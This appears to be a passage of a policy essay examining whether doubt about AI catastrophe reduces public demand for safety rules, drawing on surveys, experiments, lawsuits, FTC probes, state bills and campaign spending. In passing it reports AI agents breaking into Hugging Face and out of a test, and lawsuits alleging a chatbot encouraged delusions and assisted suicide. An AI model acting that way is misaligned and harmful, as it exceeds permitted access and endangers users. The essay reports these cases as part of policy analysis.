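In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of adults support standards and only 73% are concerned, so at least 13% of adults must support standards without having said they were concerned. That is about half of the 27% who didn't express concern. The published totals don't show exactly how the unconcerned answered the question about standards.

Two of those 27 points are people who gave no answer. Even if all of them supported standards, at least 11 points of support came from the 25% who said they weren't concerned, or 44% of that group. Even if all of the 9% who opposed standards were unconcerned, they would make up only 36% of the unconcerned.

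The poll's totals are enough to reject the idea that doubters as a group oppose safety standards, but they don't show whether doubters support standards less than other people do. The totals would fit a public in which every concerned person and 44% of the unconcerned support standards, in which case doubters would support them far less. They would also fit one in which all of the unconcerned and a little over 80% of the concerned support them.

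The result is similar for people who think a catastrophe is unlikely. In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, 22% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, but 70% wanted a government body to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. So at least 48% of adults wanted a regulator without expecting extinction, and they made up more than 60% of everyone who didn't expect it.

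Even people who are optimistic about AI rarely want less regulation. In the YouGov survey, 31% expected AI to have positive effects on society and 4% wanted it to be less regulated. Even if everyone in that 4% were an optimist, they would make up only about one in eight optimists.

### Do worried people want more?

Testing this properly requires asking the same people how dangerous they think AI is and what rules they want. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults that asked about perceived danger, trust, political orientation and two kinds of policy. These were policies to slow AI development and outright bans on certain things, such as AI smarter than humans.

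Perceived danger was the strongest predictor of support for both slowing AI and bans. Among people alike in trust, politics, age and the other traits in the analysis, those who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived danger scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI and 0.59 higher on support for bans. On a seven-point scale, people who scored one point lower on perceived danger scored about half a point lower on support for slowing AI. Someone two points below average in perceived danger, and average in everything else, would score about 3.8 on slowing AI and 3.5 on bans, which is slight opposition to both because 4 is neutral.

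This is good evidence that doubters want weaker rules of these two kinds, but only one of the four statements averaged in the danger scale is about extinction. The other three are about harm to the respondent, to people in the United States and to future generations. Respondents agreed less with the extinction statement than with any of the others. Someone who expects AI to harm future generations but thinks extinction is absurd could score quite high. The survey also measured everything at once, so a general dislike of AI could produce both the fear and the demand for rules.

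Slowing AI and banning it are also much more drastic than requiring tests. A rule is worth having if the harm it prevents is greater than its cost. If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the fraction of the risk that the rule removes and *C* the cost of the rule, the condition is

p × r × L > C, or p > C / (rL).

Doubt about the danger may greatly reduce demand for expensive safety rules while hardly affecting demand for cheap ones, which would explain how safety standards can be so popular among people who aren't very worried. Suppose, using invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A testing rule that costs $1 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is worth having if the catastrophe is more than 0.1% likely. A pause that costs $100 billion and removes half the risk is worth having only if the likelihood is above 2%. Someone who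 puts the danger at 1% should therefore want the testing and reject the pause.

The link between perceived risk and demand for regulation also appears outside the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity were more likely to agree that it requires regulation. But overall, agreement averaged 5.3 out of 7 and was above the midpoint in every country.

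Lundgren and Tallberg also had respondents choose between pairs of proposals with randomly assigned features. Respondents chose proposals to protect people's safety about 12 percentage points more often than proposals to promote innovation. This preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly. The random assignment shows that the safety goal itself made proposals more popular, but the experiment doesn't show that fear caused the preference, because respondents' fear of AI wasn't randomly assigned.

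*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a European analysis, found that support for legal rules depended largely on whether people thought current rules were adequate. This may be one reason why fear of AI does not always go with demand for regulation, since people who are frightened of AI can believe the law already deals with it, and people who are calm about it can still see obvious holes in the law.

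### Party and personal experience

In the Annenberg survey, Democrats and Republicans differed much more over regulation than over whether AI would harm the country. Democrats were only slightly more likely than Republicans to expect a negative impact, by 41% to 36%, but 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had regulated AI too little. The five-point gap in pessimism can't easily explain the 22-point gap over regulation. Respondents were judging what the government had done, so Republicans may have been reluctant to criticize a Republican administration.

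Questions about particular rules avoid this problem, and the parties answer them much more similarly. The AI Policy Institute found that 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear relationship between left-right ideology and support for regulation. In Bullock and colleagues' data, conservatives were slightly more likely to support bans before adjusting for trust and perceived danger.

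People who use AI a lot are less pessimistic about it, but most of them still want more regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. But 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users. The two groups differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of pessimism, but a 25-point difference in pessimism came with only an eight-point difference in support for more regulation.

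Differences by age are harder to interpret because the polls conflict. The AI Policy Institute found that voters under 35 were the least concerned about AI. Only 50% of them preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters, which fits the idea that people who doubt the danger want weaker rules. But Annenberg found that adults under 30 were the most pessimistic age group, and AP-NORC also found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. Polls that anyone can join, like the institute's, have a poor record with young respondents, so its age pattern is weak evidence.

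### Distrust, jobs and children

People who don't expect a catastrophe may still want inspectors because they don't trust the companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Verasight found that 43% thought the AI industry's own proposals for regulation were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public. 49% wanted the government to have the final say when it disagrees with a company about safety, and 16% wanted the company to have it.

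Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted AI companies were less keen to slow AI down. This effect fell by about half once the analysis included perceived danger, and the effect on support for bans disappeared. Part of what looks like distrust of AI companies may therefore be fear of their products, but the remaining distrust gives people who doubt the danger a separate reason to want rules.

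Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. This result can be reconciled with that of Bullock and colleagues because the two studies asked about different kinds of trust. Bullock and colleagues asked whether people trusted AI developers to put safety before profit and to control what they build, which is close to asking whether regulation is needed. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about confidence in technology companies in general, which someone can have while still thinking AI needs a regulator.

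People also want safety rules because of more ordinary harms. In the Annenberg survey, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on privacy over the next ten years, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Fortune reported that one respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* but told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

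In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which of these concerns people find most compelling. They want to mobilize the public for AI regulation and were looking for the best message. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst.

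One message has to come last in a contest like this, so the last-place message may still have an effect. The test also didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind or contacted a politician. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore produce less demand for rules than you'd expect from its score.

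Fairness seems to be a weaker motive, or at least one that is harder to convey in a short message. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that many people see AI as part of an economic system that already works against them. But messages about inequality did poorly overall, although people aged 25 to 34 responded to them most strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey shows some sign of a class difference. People with high incomes, high education and professional jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than people with none of these. The same group was more in favor of leaving regulation to governments than to companies, so it wasn't simply against rules.

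### What happens when a message changes beliefs

Experiments can show whether changing people's beliefs changes their demand for safety rules. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested this with 2,142 Americans in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. People who read a positive message about AI's effect on the environment became more optimistic about that effect and less supportive of regulation. This fits the second premise, but the experiment concerned an everyday harm, and reassurance about electricity use may work differently from reassurance about extinction.

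*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on extinction messages. Across three studies in 2024, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain were randomly assigned to read five headlines with short introductions, or none. The headlines were about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. Those about existential risks raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The second study also measured support for AI policies, but the main article reports results only for beliefs about AI.

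We can roughly estimate the effect on demand from the relationship that Bullock and colleagues found. A quarter of a point on a five-point scale equals almost 0.4 points on a seven-point one. If overall perceived danger rose by that much, support for slowing AI would rise by a little under 0.2 points out of seven. If only agreement with the extinction statement rose, support would rise by about 0.04 points. This assumes that the relationship is causal, which nobody has shown. Even so, one set of headlines probably has little effect on what people want from government, but years of coverage could have much more.

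Field's experiment, which randomly assigned short readings to AI experts, found no clear change, but a long talk can have a larger effect on people who choose to attend it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and discussion at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. However, an audience that starts at 50% is very unusual, and the study had no comparison group. After the event, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority, though agreeing with that is not the same as supporting a particular law.

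### When experts agree or disagree

The gateway belief model is a theory from climate change research about how expert opinion influences the public. According to the model, learning that scientists agree changes people's beliefs about the problem, which then changes how much they worry and what they want done.

van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested the model on 1,104 Americans. Some of them read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. This raised their estimate of scientific agreement by about 13 percentage points compared with a control group. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more convinced and more worried, and those who became more worried tended to want more action.

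The effect shrinks at each step. Across all the paths in the published model, one extra point of perceived agreement produces about 0.04 extra points of support for action on a 100-point scale, so a 13-point rise produces about half a point. Only the first step was randomized, so people whose worry rose may have become keener on action for some other reason. *The Gateway Belief Model*, a replication with 6,301 Americans, supported the same sequence of changes, but a larger sample doesn't rule out that possibility.

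At least one study has tested the model on AI, but it concerned AI's benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement increased support for AI research. The messages worked indirectly, by making people see more agreement and then feel more favorable and hopeful. Expert opinion can therefore influence attitudes to AI, but these experiments provide little evidence about whether it would make people want stricter rules.

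A test about AI danger would face a difficulty that climate researchers didn't have, because AI experts don't agree on how great the danger is. Researchers could honestly tell participants that the median AI researcher in 2023 put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%. That could alarm someone who had assumed it was zero and reassure someone who had assumed it was 30%. The average effect on demand for safety rules could then be close to zero even if the message changed many people's views.

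Visible disagreement about the danger may itself weaken demand for safety rules. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which even a small amount of perceived scientific dissent reduced support for environmental policy. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* describes a later climate study of misinformation that makes scientists seem more divided than they are. If AI works the same way, prominent skeptics could reduce pressure on labs by making the matter look unsettled, even if they persuade no one that AI is safe. This is plausible, but 86% support for safety standards during a very public dispute suggests that the effect is small or limited to more drastic measures.

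Experts who disagree about the risk of extinction may still agree about safety rules, as Pinker and Alexander seem to. A message describing that agreement would be accurate, and it would test whether experts' views on policy matter more to the public than their estimates of that risk.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some doubters say they want stronger rules, but for different harms. They think talk of extinction takes attention away from problems such as biased decisions and misinformation. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If they are right, belief in extinction risk could weaken pressure on labs over the harms the labs are already causing.

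*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has certain effects, including more hype and investment in AI and more prominence for technology executives. The second is that talk with these effects distracts from present harms. The paper questions both. It argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, which then gave people more reason to worry about extinction. It also argues that more investment needn't distract anyone, since a larger industry attracts more scrutiny of its everyday failures too. The paper does accept that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could be a distraction.

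Hoes and Gilardi tested the argument that attention to existential risks distracts people from immediate harms, and they found no consistent sign of this. People who read about existential risks remained more convinced that AI would cause immediate harms than that it would cause a catastrophe. In the second study, these readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline statistically significant result after correction for multiple tests. The larger third study did not replicate this result.

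This is strong evidence about readers but much weaker evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A reader can worry about two risks at once more easily than a small regulator can investigate both. The same paper cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave out documented harms. Testing that would require counting hearings, grants and enforcement cases on present harms before and after extinction became a major topic.

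How much the two causes compete also depends on the policy. Money spent on superintelligence research can't also pay for an audit of hiring software. But a law that makes labs report serious incidents, or protects employees who disclose them, could help with both.

### What skeptical and worried researchers want

Among AI researchers, too, some who doubt catastrophe still care about safety. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, while about 42% gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance. If the same people answered both questions, at least 12% of respondents were in both groups, which is more than a quarter of those with low estimates. However, it is easier to support more research than to support rules, especially for people who might receive the funding.

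The best-known skeptics ask for rules. Narayanan and Kapoor favor legal liability and governance standards over drastic measures, while many worried researchers would go further, including those who signed the 2023 call for a pause. This difference fits the idea that doubt mostly reduces demand for expensive measures. The skeptics' rules could still put as much pressure on labs, because the threat of a large damages award could easily worry a company more than a testing rule that nobody enforces.

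The views of a few prominent people don't show what skeptical researchers in general want. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) collected the right kind of data. It asked 120 AI experts and 400 American voters how likely and how serious 18 AI dangers were, how fast AI development should go, and whether companies, governments or international bodies should manage the risks. But 120 experts are too few to compare skeptical and worried experts precisely. If they split evenly between the two groups, the margin of error on the difference could be as large as 18 percentage points. A survey of a thousand researchers would reduce that to about six, and could ask separately about testing, liability and a pause.

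## How public demands reach AI labs, and what blocks them

Most Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards, but as of early December 2026 no federal law required them to. The third premise is that careless labs face few consequences because few people insist on them. This fits the history of new safety laws fairly well, but it fits lawsuits and investigations less well, because a single injured customer or determined official can start those.

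### Seven ways to make carelessness costly

| Channel | What sets it off | What someone has to believe | Strength in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New laws | A legislative majority and an executive who will sign | The harm is serious enough to justify the cost of a rule | Mostly disclosure duties in US states, wider rules in the EU |
| Regulators | An incident, a complaint or an official's initiative | A company may have broken an existing law | Growing, with a federal investigation under way |
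| Lawsuits | An injured person or a state attorney general | A product, or a false claim about it, did harm | Growing, but most of the major safety cases are undecided |
| Customers | A scandal or a better rival | Another product would serve them better | Weak |
| Investors | A threat to profits | Carelessness or new rules will cost money | They can sell but often can't outvote founders |
| Staff | A conflict with managers | The company is taking unacceptable risks | Considerable, but risky for the individual |
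| Press | A leak, resignation or accident | Readers will care | Strong at drawing attention, with no penalties of its own |

Only laws aimed at catastrophes depend on many officials taking catastrophe seriously. A court in an injury case decides whether a product hurt a particular person, and a consumer protection agency decides whether a company misled its customers. Disclosure duties can appeal both to people who worry about AI danger and to skeptics, since a skeptic who thinks the labs exaggerate should want to see their test results.

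Liability works less well against the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and after human extinction there would be no courts to make it pay. If a lab worth $1 trillion did $10 trillion of damage, other people would bear at least nine tenths of the loss.

### Investigations and suits in 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC was looking for possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*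 (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

The FTC is using powers it already had, so it could act without a vote on whether AI might end the world. Its questions about safety incidents are still close to what worried researchers care about, because an agent that breaks out of a test is a failure of ordinary safeguards and may also be a sign of worse to come.

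Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also accuse the chatbot of encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting suicide and violence or failing to discourage them. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

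These suits could cost OpenAI a lot of money without making it much more careful about losing control of its models. A company sued over harm to teenagers will probably spend money on checking users' ages and on how its chatbot responds to despair. It might also become more careful about every safety claim it makes, but the suits give it no direct reason to test whether a model would resist shutdown.

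### Staff and investors

Researchers inside a lab know things that regulators and reporters don't, so their willingness to speak affects several other channels for public pressure. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

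The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, the outside evaluation group, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Either way, colleagues who saw what happened may now hesitate to contact an outsider. California's 2025 law gives them some protection by letting whistleblowers sue a company that retaliates against them, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. But the law protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities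 and certain people within the company, not to an outside evaluator like METR.

Investors have less power over Anthropic than shareholders usually have over a public company. According to its October filing to sell shares, a trust has the right to elect a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. Fortune reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) that the seven co-founders' holding company has a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose that control only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

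Shareholders' limited power over Anthropic doesn't obviously make it less careful. Shareholders tend to want growth, so founders and trustees who worry about AI can more easily accept a costly delay if nobody can vote them out. But if the founders and trustees stop worrying, shareholders who want more caution can do little except sell.

Investors can still hurt companies by selling their shares. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) describes a $2.5 trillion sell-off of technology shares in the days after the November midterm elections and links it to the new Congress. If that link is real, the prospect of regulation costs companies money before any law passes. But share prices fall for many reasons, and the sell-off also hit Apple, which is not a frontier AI lab.

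### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper has a theory of why companies often get rules they like even when most voters would prefer others. Morgan and Ibsen's *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes his 2011 book: "business power goes down as political salience goes up". On an issue that few voters follow, officials depend on companies for technical knowledge, reporters write little, and a politician who defies the industry wins no votes for it. Companies can then shape the rules in working groups and private meetings. Once voters are watching, a politician who sides with business can lose an election over it, and rivals have a reason to bring it up.

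On this theory, a large majority in a poll has very little influence unless its members follow the issue, so many people in a country could fear AI without putting any pressure on the labs.

Business sometimes loses on issues that get little public attention, and the issues that do get attention change over time. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) concluded that quiet politics had survived a decade of populism. He and Taeku Lee now argue that corporate scandals can disrupt it, as they explained to Grossmann (2026) in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* The European Center for Populism Studies interview *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’* describes scandals as "earthquakes" that release pressure built up unseen.

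The US Senate's first big effort on AI was a series of nine closed-door forums held in 2023 by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. The forums gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). The resulting report emphasized new funding and had little about guardrails. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk systems and personal data then stalled. Hickok and Rotenberg, who had objected to the secrecy at the time, blame it in part. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. A divided Senate also fails to pass many bills that it debates in public, so this case is consistent with Hickok and Rotenberg's explanation but isn't strong evidence for it.

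Data centers are an AI issue that voters have paid attention to and acted on. Hickok and Rotenberg report that in 2026 voters chose restrictions on data centers in 46 of 47 local ballot measures. In an exit poll they cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so the poll doesn't show how many of those voters were thinking about the safety of AI models. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of the Democrats' success to anger over data centers in particular.

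In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht doubts that rising attention to AI will put AI policy at the center of politics. The midterms partly support him. A voter can punish a senator over a data center's effect on power bills without learning how that senator voted on safety audits. The public may therefore pay close attention to AI as a whole but little to the wording of an audit requirement.

Accidents can draw attention to the technical questions. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add rules on containing models to the leading House bill, Kelley (2026) reported in August in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. A legislator can want such rules after a single break-in, whether or not he believes AI could cause human extinction.

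### California's two bills

The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes Senate Bill 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to have a way to turn off models they controlled. The attorney general could have held developers liable if those models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety.

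Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, fearing it would hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that catastrophic threats might emerge quickly. In a statement released through the California State Senate, it called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety.

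Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 without denying the danger. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public a "false sense of security". He warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also worried about curtailing innovation. His stated reasons don't include doubt about catastrophe, though politicians don't always give their real reasons.

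Newsom then convened a group of experts, and a year later he signed Senate Bill 53. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that the law focuses on transparency and risk management and creates no new liability for harms caused by AI. Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but private citizens can't sue over noncompliance, according to the National Law Review.

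That $1 million penalty is small for the companies it covers. The law's heaviest duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue, and the penalty is 0.2% of that. For a lab with $10 billion in revenue, it is 0.01%. Fines for repeated violations would add up, and a public finding that a lab had lied about its safety work might hurt the lab more than the fine.

The change from the first bill to the second fits Culpepper's theory, since the industry's opponents lost the liability provision on an issue that few voters were following. But a simple version of the third premise doesn't easily explain why the legislature passed the stronger bill at all. A few determined legislators and advocacy groups got it as far as the governor with little pressure from voters. A small, organized group can evidently supply some of the pressure that the premise expects from the public.

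### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law had a similar history. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to the version legislators had passed. The changes brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Large developers will have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The act takes effect in January 2027, so it hasn't yet had a chance to change how labs behave.

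### The fight over state laws

Since then, much of the argument in Washington has been about preemption, or whether federal law should override state law and stop states from regulating AI at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Under Culpepper's theory, business should have had the advantage because few voters were following the issue, but governors and attorneys general of both parties had campaigned against the ban. Like the advocates in California, they could press Congress hard without a mass movement.

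President Trump tried to block state AI laws without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. An executive order in December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules can override laws like Colorado's AI Act. The FTC was also investigating AI labs under its own rules at the time.

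None of these steps was a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state laws. The threats may have worked anyway. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it by the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI. EPIC says the new version removes many important safety and testing requirements.

In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft federal law that would have preempted state rules for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft came out just after Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI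 Goes Federal*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* includes the objection that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

Suppose Congress requires a safety audit every year and Illinois requires one every six months. If the federal law is a ceiling, the labs can ignore the Illinois rule, but if it is a floor, they must follow both.

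Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. It would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte promises that the bill will "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and keep the United States ahead in AI. When a Republican sponsor talks this way about a bill that limits the states, the dispute is no longer between people who believe in the danger and people who don't.

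Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January in the November elections. On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let stronger state laws stand, and Senator John Hickenlooper asked the two candidates for majority leader for a plan for "responsible regulation" from their first day. Hickenlooper (2026) wants Congress to require outside evaluation of models, create a select committee on AI, and consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people in control. One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation and developer liability (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

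Politicians' sense of what voters care about can apparently change fast. In April, hardly any senior congressional staff expected AI to be a top issue for midterm voters, but seven months later, someone who wanted to lead the Senate was being judged on AI safety. Passing a law takes longer, and any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Europe's law and its delays

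The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, before most of the events that alarmed Americans. It requires companies that make the most capable general models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide yearly revenue. For a lab with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

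In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone another part of the law, on high-risk uses of AI such as hiring software, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to 2028 for AI built into certain products. It argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. Industry had also complained strongly about the burden. The proposal didn't change the start date for the duties on the most capable models. Skepticism about extinction can't easily explain the delay, because the postponed rules concern harms that few people doubt. Late in November 2026, Hickok and Rotenberg described the AI Act as still being implemented.

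Europe's law counts against the third premise if the premise means that strong rules require many voters to demand them. No mass movement of voters demanded duties for makers of frontier models in 2024. But Europe has few frontier labs of its own, which makes strict rules easier for its politicians to support.

### Money in elections

Eight of the largest technology companies spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to *Capitol Hill Climbing* (Hillier). In the 2026 elections, AI money also went through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. *What AI companies want for their midterm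 millions* (Stan, July 2026) says such spending aims to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

Another network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) cites campaign records showing that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it went to elections. People and companies in the AI industry were therefore funding both sides.

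The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Since Bores had more of the networks' money behind him and lost to a candidate with a similar position, the result is poor evidence that money can defeat the cause of AI safety.

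Leading the Future did even worse in November. It spent $4.8 million, its most on any competitive race, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

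Super PACs can still affect politicians who never face their ads. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that the cryptocurrency industry's groups get much of their power in Congress from legislators' fear of them. The groups protect their reputation by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake, the largest, won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. If AI groups work the same way, they don't have to convince voters that AI is safe. A legislator who believes the warnings about AI might still drop an audit bill to avoid facing an $8 million campaign. That threat has been weaker since the November midterms.

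### The argument from China

Opponents of strict rules often argue that slowing American labs would let China take the lead. This argument holds only if the rule would slow American labs substantially, Chinese labs would overtake them as a result, and that outcome would be worse than the danger the rule prevents. The worry is reasonable because American law doesn't bind Chinese labs. The argument is strongest against a long pause by one country. If American labs were six months ahead, a three-week safety test would leave most of their lead intact, while a one-year pause could eliminate it.

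The timing of the argument makes some people suspicious. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points out that companies spent 2023 insisting they were very worried about safety and "firmly pro-regulation", then shifted their emphasis to competition and national security under the Trump administration. This is decent evidence that some companies were opportunistic, but their argument could still be right.

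People can accept the argument without doubting the danger, and believing in the danger can even strengthen it. According to the 2023 *Nature* editorial on AI doomsday talk, which the AI Now Institute excerpts, the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it and weakens the case for regulating the industry. A senator who thinks superhuman AI could decide the next war has more reason to fear losing that race than one who thinks AI is a fad. But people who fear China can also support safety rules. Van Hollen's plan combines mandatory evaluation with stronger export controls, which are meant to keep advanced chips from rivals.

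### Are the warnings marketing?

Cynics say the labs' warnings are both marketing and an attempt at regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself, in this case by burdening its rivals.

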